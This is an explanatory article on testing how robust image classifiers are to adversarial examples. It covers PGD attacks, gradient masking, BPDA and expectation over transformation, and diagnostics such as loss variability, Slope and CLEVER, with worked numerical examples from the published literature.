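# Indicators of attack failure: what a failed gradient-based attack says about whether an adversarial example exists

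## What a gradient-based attack does and what its failure leaves open

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though it lies within a small, stated distance of an input the model classifies correctly. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat "cat", somebody changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the label becomes "dog". Researchers search for such inputs partly out of concern for security and partly because a deliberate search finds errors that random testing would miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has a chance of just under 0.1 per cent of seeing it fail.

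The usual way to look for an adversarial example is a gradient-based attack, which follows the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. If the attack finds one, the model is vulnerable. If it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak, and the two cases can look the same. Researchers have often concluded that a model was robust when the search was too weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) report that of the hundreds of defences proposed by then, only a handful had robustness claims that held up. They attribute this to weak attacks that made vulnerable networks look robust.

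### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the input, a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and let δ be the change that the attacker adds to it. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any one pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of δ, which allows a large change to a few pixels or a slight one to many. Carlini and colleagues spell out the assumption behind either choice, which is that a change this small does not alter what the picture shows, so a new label is a mistake. Definitions differ slightly in what they require of the starting input. The definition in *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) requires the model to classify it correctly. Without that condition,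 an input that the model already gets wrong would count as its own adversarial example, with δ = 0.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, who devised six warning signs for attacks of this kind, write the search as

minimise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

L is a loss that falls as the model comes closer to erring. The attacker needs it because the predicted label switches abruptly from right to wrong, which leaves no slope to follow. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. One common choice of L is the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, which is negative when the model errs. Another choice is based on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The attacker wants to raise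 the cross-entropy that training lowers, so L is cross-entropy with its sign reversed.

The most popular way to attack the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. A run starts somewhere in the allowed region, at x itself or at a random point within the budget. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the derivative of L with respect to every pixel while the network's weights stay fixed. In the ℓ∞ version the attack keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves each pixel by a fixed step size α in the direction that lowers L. The new point may lie outside the allowed region, so a projection Π carries it back to the nearest point inside. One iteration is therefore

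xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign ∇L(xₖ) ).

For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection is clipping. For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and a step of 2/255. If the derivative at that pixel stays positive, four steps lower it to 0.469, the edge of the budget. A fifth step would take it to 0.461, but the projection returns it to 0.469. Under the same conditions, a pixel that started at 0.010 would reach 0, the bottom of the valid range, on its second step and stay there.

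The attack stops after a fixed number of iterations and returns one point. In the general algorithm that Pintor and colleagues set out, this is the point with the lowest loss among those on the path that fool the model. It may not be the last point on the path. Testers often repeat the attack from several random starts and count it as successful if any run succeeds. If parts of a model lack usable derivatives, the attacker can compute the gradients on a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and then try the result on the target.

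### What a failure covers

When an attack succeeds, anyone can check the result by measuring the returned point's distance from x and running the model on it once to see the wrong label. A failure gives no comparable proof of robustness, because robustness at x is a claim about all of x's neighbours. Twenty runs of 100 iterations visit about 2,000 points, and Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours of a single image from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, at more than 10²⁰⁰. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this asymmetry in research on defences, where an attacker needs only one method that works but the defender must show that none does.

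A search that visits few points can still be reliable. On a bowl-shaped loss, a short descent with sensible steps finds the minimum, so the unvisited points don't matter. Neural network losses are not bowl-shaped, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the final losses were still tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The experiment is good evidence for their conjecture but weaker evidence that no adversarial example exists, because 100,000 runs that all missed the same points could also end at similar losses.

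This one-sidedness carries over to robust accuracy, the number that papers report, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 images right and the attack finds adversarial examples for 450 of those. Robust accuracy is then 50 per cent. Any of the remaining 500 images may also have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the share of images that have none could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on that share, and adding another search can lower it but never raise it.

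How loose the bound is depends on the search. *Scaling up the Randomized Gradient-free Adversarial Attack* (2019) reports a difference of more than 22 per cent between the upper bounds from two attacks on one MNIST model. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, ran automatically assembled combinations of attacks on 45 leading defences from a public leaderboard, and in 29 cases improved on the best evaluation then known. Some researchers instead report the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model. An attack gives an upper bound on that size too, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

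### A search that never moves

A gradient-based attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, as a one-dimensional case shows. The input is x = 0.5 and the budget is ε = 0.2, so the allowed region runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The margin is 1 up to 0.6, then falls linearly to −1 at 0.7. The model is right at 0.5 and wrong at every allowed point above 0.65, so 0.68 is an adversarial example within the budget. PGD starts at 0.5, computes a derivative of zero, and doesn't move. More iterations or a larger step size wouldn't help, because each update is the step size multiplied by zero.

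If a second model has a margin of 1 across the whole region, no adversarial example exists there. PGD still computes the same zero gradients, stays at the same point and returns the same failure, so the two models can't be distinguished from the attack records.

Random starts help here. A quarter of the region, from 0.6 to 0.7, lies on the slope, and a run that begins there succeeds. One random start therefore misses with probability 0.75, and ten independent starts all miss with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 0.056. But random starts stop working in many dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784. If there are just ten such coordinates and the margin depends on the smallest, all ten must start above 0.6 for any derivative to be nonzero. The probability of that is (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million.

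In a similar published example, Goodfellow placed a staircase function, ceil(cx)/c, in front of an ordinary network. With c = 255, the staircase only rounds the image to 8-bit precision, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere. His target was CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients sampled around the input. Those zeros would produce an estimate of near-perfect robustness. CLEVER formally excludes functions that jump, so he also replaced the jumps with steep ramps. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a nonzero derivative arbitrarily small.

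Ordinary computer arithmetic can flatten a loss without any staircase. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from the gradient of cross-entropy,

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

where z_y and p_y are the logit and the probability of the true class and the sum runs over the other classes. As the model's confidence in the true class approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. If the true class leads by 200 logits, a rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, and single-precision arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is near 10⁻⁴⁵, stores it as exactly 0. Divide all the logits by 10 and the lead shrinks to 20. The rival's probability is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is tiny, but a step that uses only the sign of the gradient needs no more.

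The division leaves the predicted class unchanged at every input, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist before and after. Croce and Hein tried it on a published model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with divisors of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, the gradient was zero at almost every coordinate and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. All four versions are equally robust, even if their measured robust accuracy differs. Researchers are still studying such rounding errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses a loss function designed to limit the harm that floating-point errors do to attacks.

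A search can fail even if it optimises its loss perfectly. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a three-class network that still correctly classifies the point of highest loss. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at one allowed point and 0.45, 0.55 and 0 at another. Cross-entropy is 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so an attack that maximises it would choose the first point over the second, even though only the second is misclassified. The margin avoids this problem because its lowest value within the budget is negative whenever an adversarial example exists (ties aside), though the search is not guaranteed to reach that value.

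Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are missing, flat or misleading even though adversarial examples exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as the local gradient not usefully lining up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues introduced "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case of defences whose design necessarily masks the gradient, through operations without a derivative, randomness when the model runs, or computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Croce and Hein, among others, use the two terms interchangeably. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can stop an attack without removing any adversarial examples.

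Gradient masking can be unintentional. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) studies it in networks whose training limits what they reveal about individual training records. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports a recent case. It compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient and instead estimates the slope from differences in the loss at nearby points. SPSA was the weaker attack on every model except a classifier with a Laplace kernel, and the paper concludes that this classifier masks its gradients and the others do not. The claim about the Laplace classifier is safer than the claim about the others, because SPSA exposes a fault in PGD when it succeeds where PGD fails, but it could also do worse than PGD when both attacks are missing adversarial examples.

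### How much a failure tells

Mu and Lim hold that a failed attack gives no information about whether the input is robust. As a matter of deduction they are right, because both possibilities survive. As a claim about probability it is too strong, and Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let p be the probability, before the attack, that the input has no adversarial example. Let β be the miss rate, the probability that the attack fails on an input that does have one. On an input without an adversarial example the attack fails for certain. Hence

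P(robust | attack failed) = p / (p + (1 − p)β).

If p = 0.5, a failure raises the probability of robustness to 0.95 when β = 0.05, but only to 0.53 when β = 0.9. A failure is informative when a low miss rate makes robustness substantially more probable, as in the first case. A failure multiplies the odds of robustness by 1/β, which is 20 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. At β = 1 a failure leaves the probability unchanged, and Mu and Lim's statement is exactly true. PGD started at 0.5 in the one-dimensional example is such an attack. At β = 0 a failure proves that no adversarial example exists. Exact verification, a computation that either finds an adversarial example or rules one out, is meant to provide this proof.

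The result also depends on the starting probability. With p = 0.1, the same two miss rates give 0.69 and 0.11. A low p seems sensible for a new defence, given how poorly earlier ones fared, and Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the null hypothesis for any defence should be that it is not robust.

The miss rate β also determines how far a reported robust accuracy overstates the true one. Here c is the accuracy without an attack, a is the reported robust accuracy, and r is the true share of inputs that the model gets right and that have no adversarial example. The attack fails on all of r and on a fraction β of the remaining c − r, so a = r + β(c − r), which gives r = (a − βc)/(1 − β). For the model above, with c = 0.95 and a = 0.50, r is 0.476 if the miss rate is 0.05 and 0.05 if the miss rate is 0.5. A reported robust accuracy of 50 per cent is therefore possible both for a fairly robust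 model and for one with almost no robustness.

The closest published measure to β is a model's obscurity to an attack, which Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* as the gap between the model's true risk under the worst allowed perturbations and the risk that the attack measures. They recommend asking whether an evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if there were any. A miss rate can be calculated from their results for PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them. The original evaluation on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 75 per cent, and their stronger attack reduced it to below 10 per cent. Even if the model had classified every clean image correctly, the original attack must have failed on more than 72 per cent of the images that had an adversarial example. At p = 0.5, a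 failure of that attack would have raised the probability of robustness to at most 0.58.

That calculation needed the stronger attack. Until one exists, β is seldom known, because estimating it takes inputs that certainly have adversarial examples, and we don't know whether the inputs on which an attack failed have any. A miss rate measured on another model is a poor substitute, because β depends on both the attack and the model. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest everywhere, since each relies on assumptions about the model, and Croce and Hein's rescaling changes one attack's performance while leaving every decision of the classifier the same. β also depends on how the attack was implemented and run, including its step size and number of iterations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still lists unverified implementations and uneven computational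 budgets among the reasons why evaluations are misleading.

A second failed attack adds little evidence if it tends to miss the same inputs as the first. Two attacks that each miss half of the vulnerable inputs will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent, but still half if they miss the same ones. This is why Carlini and colleagues see little use in running several near-copies of one method. Repeating one attack on more inputs can also add no evidence. Suppose a model is either robust on the whole test set or masks its gradients so thoroughly that the attack fails everywhere. A thousand failures are certain in both cases, so they don't change the odds between them.

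Indicators of attack failure bear on β, the probability that the attack fails when an adversarial example exists. Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators that check for known reasons why a particular search would miss, and Zimmermann and colleagues plant an adversarial example to see whether the attack can find it. If such a check detects a problem, that is a reason to put β near 1, which returns the probability of robustness to about p, its value before the attack. The problem alone does not push that probability below p, because the failure of a search that was bound to fail is no evidence that an adversarial example exists. If the checks detect no problem, they remove some reasons for a high β but do not supply a value for it, and Pintor and colleagues caution that a different, more powerful attack may still succeed.

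## Checks on the loss surface around the input

Some causes of a high miss rate lie in the loss that the attack follows, so a tester can check for them before running any attack. Two of the six indicators from Pintor and colleagues do this. I₁ tests whether there is a gradient to follow, and I₂ tests whether the loss is steady enough near the input for the gradient to be useful. Pintor and colleagues compute both on ten randomly chosen inputs, and if either indicator triggers on any of them, they repair the loss before attacking the remaining inputs.

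### Missing gradients

I₁ equals 1 if the gradient of the loss at x is zero in every coordinate or if computing it returns an error, and 0 otherwise. An error suggests that the model has a component without a derivative, such as JPEG compression of the image before classification. If the gradient is zero, PGD stays at its starting point, as in the one-dimensional example.

Zero gradients also occur in undefended models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. At each of 20 PGD steps, it tested whether the largest absolute derivative was exactly zero, the same condition used in the pseudo-code for I₁. On a small convolutional network, all 500 filled-in bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step. On a 20-layer residual network, all 1,000 images did, both filled and empty. A linear classifier had no zero gradients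 on the same kind of image. The paper attributes the zeros to rounding at the final softmax layer, where the networks had reached a confidence of 1.0. Croce and Hein removed the same fault by rescaling logits.

The zeros were less common on a second, harder set of ballot images, so a fault of this kind may affect some inputs and not others. If it affects one input in twenty, a check on ten random inputs will miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.6. I₁ also checks only whether the gradient is exactly zero, so a gradient of size 10⁻³⁰ passes. PGD with the sign operation can still use such a gradient, but an attack that steps in proportion to the raw gradient would hardly move.

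For a component without a usable derivative, the standard repair is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues proposed. The attacker runs the real component h when computing the model's output, but substitutes the derivative of a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

∇ₓ f(h(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = h(x).

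*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) justifies this on the grounds that JPEG compression and reduced colour depth leave the image roughly unchanged, so h(x) ≈ x.

Suppose h rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.1 and the margin is 1 − 2u, where u is the rounded value. At x = 0.32 the pixel rounds to 0.3, the margin is 0.4 and the true derivative is zero. BPDA uses −2 instead, so the attack raises the pixel. A step of 0.02 takes it to 0.34, which still rounds to 0.3, so the margin stays at 0.4. The next step takes it to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4, and the margin falls to 0.2. The attack made progress by continuing after a step that didn't change the loss.

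The stand-in can also be wrong. If h inverted the picture as well as rounding it, using the identity as the stand-in would move every pixel in the wrong direction. I₁ can't detect this, because the substituted gradient is neither zero nor missing. An attack that uses BPDA may therefore fail because of a poor stand-in, even when an adversarial example exists.

The fix for defensive distillation, an early and well-known defence, is simpler. Defensive distillation trains a network to imitate another network's outputs in a way that saturates the last layer. The loss around each training example becomes almost a step function, flat nearly everywhere, and the cross-entropy gradient is numerically zero. Pintor and colleagues found that this triggers I₁. When they computed the loss from the logits, before the softmax, the attack had a usable gradient. The network's decisions are the same in both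 cases, so I₁ depends on the loss as well as the model.

### Loss variability

Gradients can also exist everywhere and still mislead an attack. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer passes on only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. For example, if k = 1 and two units output 0.501 and 0.500, only the first unit's output is passed on. With a weight of 3, it contributes 1.503 to the next layer. If a tiny change to the image raises the second unit's output to 0.502, that output is passed on instead and, with a weight of −3, contributes −1.506. These switches break the loss surface into many small pieces with jumps between them, and the gradient on one piece gives little information about the loss on the next.

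Pintor and colleagues measure such instability with the loss variability V(x). They compute the loss L₀ at the input, draw s random points from a small ball of radius r around it, compute the losses L₁ to Lₛ there, and take the average relative change:

V(x) = min( (1/s) Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀| , 1 ).

The paper uses s = 100 and r = 0.001, and I₂ triggers when V reaches 10 per cent. The cap applies to the average rather than to each term, so a single point can trigger I₂. If 99 neighbours have the same loss as x and the last has a loss eleven times as large, its relative change is 10 and V is 10 per cent.

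To set the threshold, they averaged V over ten inputs for each of nine models. Six of the results are:

| Model | Mean V | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Random input transformations | 1.000 | vary from one evaluation to the next |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.407 | jump between neighbouring points |
| Undefended network | 0.022 | usable |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.0006 | usable |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.0001 | usable |
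| Defensive distillation, cross-entropy loss | 0.000 | zero |

None of the other three models exceeded 0.032. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would have classified every sampled input identically. Pintor and colleagues chose the low end of this range because they consider it worse to miss a flawed evaluation than to question a sound one. Only two models lie above the gap between 0.03 and 0.41, and the threshold comes from the same models it classifies, so a new defence could easily fall within the gap.

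The two high values also have different causes. A k-winners-take-all network is deterministic, and its loss varies from point to point. The defence with random input transformations randomly distorts the image at each evaluation, so its loss varies even at a single point. V combines both effects, which the tester could separate by repeating the evaluation at x.

The repair for both problems is expectation over transformation (EoT), in which the attacker follows the gradient of an average loss. The attacker averages over the model's own random transformations if the model is randomised, or over random perturbations of the input if the model is deterministic but has a rugged loss surface. For k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 points drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255.

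When the loss has jumps, averaging its gradients over random noise can miss a slope that averaging the loss itself would reveal. Suppose the loss is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The averaged loss rises steadily from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.6, a slope of 5. But the gradient at each noisy point is zero, so the average of the gradients is also zero. To find the slope, the attacker has to compare loss values, for example by weighting each random perturbation by the loss it produces. Averaging the gradients is enough when the loss has kinks but no jumps.

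### What a low V leaves open

Distillation has the lowest V in the table, although its cross-entropy gradients are completely masked. A flat surface is stable, so V is 0 where PGD is most certain to fail. A failed attack can therefore be uninformative even when V is low, though a high V does discredit it. Pintor and colleagues use I₁ alongside I₂, and I₁ triggers on distillation.

I₁ and I₂ can both miss a misleading gradient, because V measures how much the loss changes, whereas the attack follows the slope of the loss. Consider the one-dimensional loss x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) near x = 0.5. The sine term changes the loss by at most 0.001, and V stays below 0.01. But the derivative is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which is negative at about 47 per cent of points. An attack that tries to raise this loss would step the wrong way almost half the time, and neither indicator would trigger.

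Dividing by L₀ also makes V depend on the size of the loss, not only on the roughness of the surface. Suppose the average change near an input is 0.003. If L₀ is 0.02, V is 0.15 and the indicator triggers. If L₀ is 2, V is 0.0015 and it doesn't, although the surface is just as rough. When the loss is the margin, a value of 0.02 means that the input is close to the decision boundary. The indicator can therefore trigger at the inputs that are easiest to attack.

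Dividing by L₀ is defensible for cross-entropy because, when the model is confident, the loss and its changes shrink together, and their ratio stays close to the change in the gap between the true class's logit and the next-highest logit. But in single precision, a gap of 20 makes the true class's probability round to 1 and the cross-entropy L₀ round to 0. V is then undefined, even though the gradient still has small nonzero terms for the other classes.

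The distance between the sampled points and x matters most for what V can establish. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. In that many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a typical random point is about 0.001 from x and differs from it by about 0.00002 in each value. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by 0.031, about 1,700 times as much. Pintor and colleagues chose the radius to match the step size of the attacks, but one step of the smallest size they list, 0.003 in every pixel value, covers a Euclidean distance of 0.17. Sampling at 0.001 tests whether the gradient at x represents its immediate surroundings, and V gives no information about the loss further out.

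The pseudo-code for V shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −r/2 and r/2, so it samples from a cube rather than the ball described in the text. For a CIFAR-10 image, a typical point in the cube is 0.016 from x, sixteen times as far as a typical point in the ball. If the loss is roughly linear at this scale, V grows by the same factor. If the undefended network's V of 0.022 was measured on the ball, switching to the cube would raise it to about 0.35, and I₂ would then flag a sound evaluation. If it was measured on the cube, the ball would give about 0.0014. Anyone who reuses the 10 per cent threshold needs to know which region was used to calibrate it.

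V also relies on inputs having close neighbours. This is a problem for a malware detector that reads a program's bytes, because a byte can't change by 0.001. Pintor and colleagues sampled in the network's embedding space, where each byte value corresponds to a vector, and mapped the sampled points back to bytes.

### Gradient direction and local linearity

Measuring the gradient's direction addresses the ripple problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added small Gaussian noise to an image and measured the variance of the gradient and the variance of its direction alone. They compared an ordinary image classifier with one of the same architecture trained by reinforcement learning. In that training, the network samples a class from its own predicted probabilities and receives a reward if the class is correct.

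The gradient's direction varied markedly more in the network trained by reinforcement learning, but the overall variance was lower because that network's gradients were smaller. A tester who looked only at the overall variance would have rated this network the smoother of the two.

The attack results support the directional variance measure. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the ordinary network. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, the accuracies were 16.7 and 15.4 per cent respectively. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8 per cent. Zou and colleagues conclude that training by reinforcement learning leaves the adversarial regions in place and mainly disrupts the search for them. They report the gradient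 measurements for only one architecture on one dataset, which is too little evidence to set a threshold for directional variance.

Other measures compare the loss surface with a straight line over the whole budget, which avoids V's small radius. Gomes (2022) tested several of them on CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. One is the linearisation error, which uses the gradient at x to estimate the predicted class's logit at a perturbed point. The error is the difference between this estimate and the true logit, as a fraction of the true logit. Another measure is the cosine similarity between the perturbations found by PGD and by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step across the whole budget. If the gradient at x is a good guide to the surrounding region, the similarity is near 1.

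Gomes included eleven published defences. Two of them, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, showed signs of masking, since their accuracy fell from above 70 per cent under FGSM to 39 per cent under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks. Cosine similarity and linearisation error each separated these two from the other nine. The two had cosine similarities of 0.45 and 0.48 and linearisation errors of 3.0 and 2.0, respectively. The others had cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.77 and linearisation errors of at most 0.7.

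The cosine similarity and the error don't separate masked models from undefended ones. An ordinary network had a similarity of 0.064 and an error of 3.9, and a network that had learned during training to defeat FGSM had almost the same values, 0.067 and 3.4. PGD fooled both on every test image, so strong curvature at the scale of the budget doesn't necessarily stop an iterative attack. Gomes accepts that the values depend on the architecture and asks for a reference value from a robust model of the same type. The cosine similarity also uses PGD as the standard of a good direction, so it compares two bad directions if masking defeats PGD as well.

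Gomes's plots of the loss along the gradient also show that a check close to x can miss a problem further away. In the masked networks, the loss rose steeply near x and then dropped rapidly, so a check limited to the rise would indicate a strong, reliable gradient. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) covers more distance by recording the fall in the true class's score as the FGSM step grows from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.001. This sweep would reveal such a drop in the loss, but only along one line through x.

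A well-behaved loss surface does not indicate how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Among the adversarially trained networks, the gradients at successive PGD steps agreed to a similar degree even though robust accuracy differed substantially. Aligned gradients therefore rule out one explanation for a failed attack, but they do not indicate how many inputs have adversarial examples.

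Some papers on defences still rely on much weaker evidence. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place randomly chosen small filters in front of a classifier and train the filters so that the gradients through them point in conflicting directions. They argue that the defence avoids false robustness because every part of it is differentiable. Differentiability makes masking that causes errors in the gradient computation less likely, but it does not prevent misleading gradients, and this training is designed to make gradients conflict. Guesmi and Shafique also attack the defence with BPDA and EoT, which provides better evidence than the differentiability argument.

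### Slope

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Slope* (2021), take one attack step and compare the predicted rise in the loss with the actual one. L is now the loss that the attack tries to raise, g its gradient at x, η the step size and δ the step:

S(x) = η‖g‖_q / ( L(x + δ) − L(x) ).

The numerator is how much the best step of size η would raise the loss if the loss were linear. It equals η times the norm of the gradient, using the dual of the norm that limits the step. For an ℓ∞ step, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives. With two pixels, derivatives of 3 and −1 and a step size of 0.01, the best step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, and the predicted rise is 0.04. If the loss actually rises by 0.05, S is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

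The paper gives five values, each for a single input:

- k-winners-take-all: −0.002
- distillation with cross-entropy: 0.000
- distillation with the loss computed from logits: 1.003
- undefended network: 0.260
- adversarially trained network: 1.188

Slope is at or below zero in both masked cases and above zero in the other three. It can therefore be used to detect the masking in distillation, which V cannot, and it requires one gradient and two loss evaluations instead of 101 loss evaluations. Changing the loss to repair the masking raises Slope for distillation from 0 to almost exactly 1.

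The *Slope* paper treats an S of 1 or more as ideal, an S between 0 and 1 as a sign that the direction is good but the linear prediction underestimates the rise, and any other value as a sign that the attack needs debugging. The first rule is too generous, because only values near 1 show that the predicted and actual rises agree. For example, S is 100 when the predicted rise is 1 and the actual rise is 0.01.

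The flaw in S is that it divides by the actual change in the loss. S is huge when that change is slightly positive, hugely negative when it is slightly negative, and undefined when it is zero. An average of S over many inputs can then depend mostly on the few where the loss barely changed. The measure most needs to handle flat surfaces, where the loss naturally doesn't change. If every derivative is exactly zero, the ℓ∞ step η sign(g) is zero as well, and S is 0/0. The paper nevertheless reports 0.000 for distillation and doesn't discuss division by zero. Either the gradient at that input was not exactly zero or the software filled in a value.

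Dividing the actual rise by the predicted one avoids most of this. The ratio is undefined only when the gradient is zero, which I₁ already detects. It is 0.84 for the adversarially trained network, 1.00 for distillation on logits and 3.8 for the undefended network. It is about −500 for the k-winners-take-all network, whose loss fell by roughly 500 times the predicted rise. A change that large suggests that the step crossed from one piece of the surface to another, where the gradient at x no longer applied.

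The Slope check uses ℓ∞ steps between 0.001 and 0.01, so even the longest step covers only about a third of a perturbation budget of 8/255. A loss that rises over that distance and then falls would still pass the check.

### CLEVER and the dispute over it

The checks so far look for reasons to distrust an attack. CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, uses gradients near the input to estimate robustness itself, without an attack. Let m be the true class's lead over some other class at x, measured in logits, and let K be the largest norm that the gradient of this lead takes within a distance R. Moving a distance t can reduce the lead by at most Kt. The other class therefore cannot overtake the true one within the distance

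min( m/K, R ).

If K is exact, this is a proof. For example, if the lead is 2, K is 10 and R is 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can change the order of the two classes.

Nobody can compute K exactly for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws batches of random points within R, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits a reversed Weibull distribution, a curve for the maxima of bounded quantities. The upper end of the fitted curve is the estimate of K. If the true maximum is 10 but the estimate is 4, the score is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and adversarial examples may exist well inside the supposedly safe distance. If the sampled gradients are all zero, the score is R, its highest possible value.

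This is the basis of Goodfellow's 2018 objection, which used a staircase function as its example. In his words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He pointed out that gradients can also vanish by accident, when sigmoid units saturate and the computer rounds their gradients to zero. His larger complaint was that a user who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell whether the model is robust or the gradients have vanished.

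Weng and colleagues, whose team had introduced CLEVER, replied to Goodfellow later that year. They compute gradients from the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect the score. They sample many points around the input, which makes it likely that some lie outside a small masked region. They apply BPDA to layers without a useful derivative, such as the staircase. They add that CLEVER is a tool for a network's own designers, who know what their model does to its input. They read Goodfellow's objection as being about outsiders who must estimate gradients from differences in the output.

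That reading is too narrow because backpropagation through the staircase also returns zeros, so the objection applies to designers until they replace the derivative. Using logits removes saturation at the output but not in sigmoid units deeper in the network. Random sampling helps only if the masked region is small, and the staircase masks the gradient almost everywhere.

With BPDA, the method handles the components that Weng and colleagues tested. They scored 100 ImageNet photographs on a 121-layer network without a defence, with colour depth cut from 8 bits to 3, and with JPEG compression. Against the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG, so neither transformation inflated the score. A strong attack needed an average perturbation of 0.206 against the same class. The scores were below this upper bound, as estimated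 lower bounds should be, but this is a weak test because an estimate can exceed the smallest successful perturbation and still be below the one an attack finds.

In these experiments, the testers knew which component masked the gradient and replaced its derivative by hand. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who knows of the problem and can remove it. He objected that it fails silently for users who don't know, and the reply includes no warning sign for them.

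## Checks on the path the attack took

Three of the six indicators from Pintor and colleagues use the points a finished attack visited and the loss and prediction at each one, so they can catch faults too far from the input for I₁ and I₂ to detect. I₃ tests whether the attack found an adversarial example but did not return it, I₄ whether it stopped while still making progress, and I₅ whether it succeeded only on a surrogate model.

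Keeping the record takes little extra computation, because PGD runs the model at every step anyway. *PGD Attack with TensorBoard Tracking*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML-Torch, stores the loss, the predicted class, and the sizes of the perturbation and gradient at each of ten steps. It attacks 20 CIFAR-10 images, 19 of which an undefended network classifies correctly. The predictions changed 19 times in total and the network's accuracy fell to zero, as expected if each correct prediction changed once and never changed back.

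### Silent success

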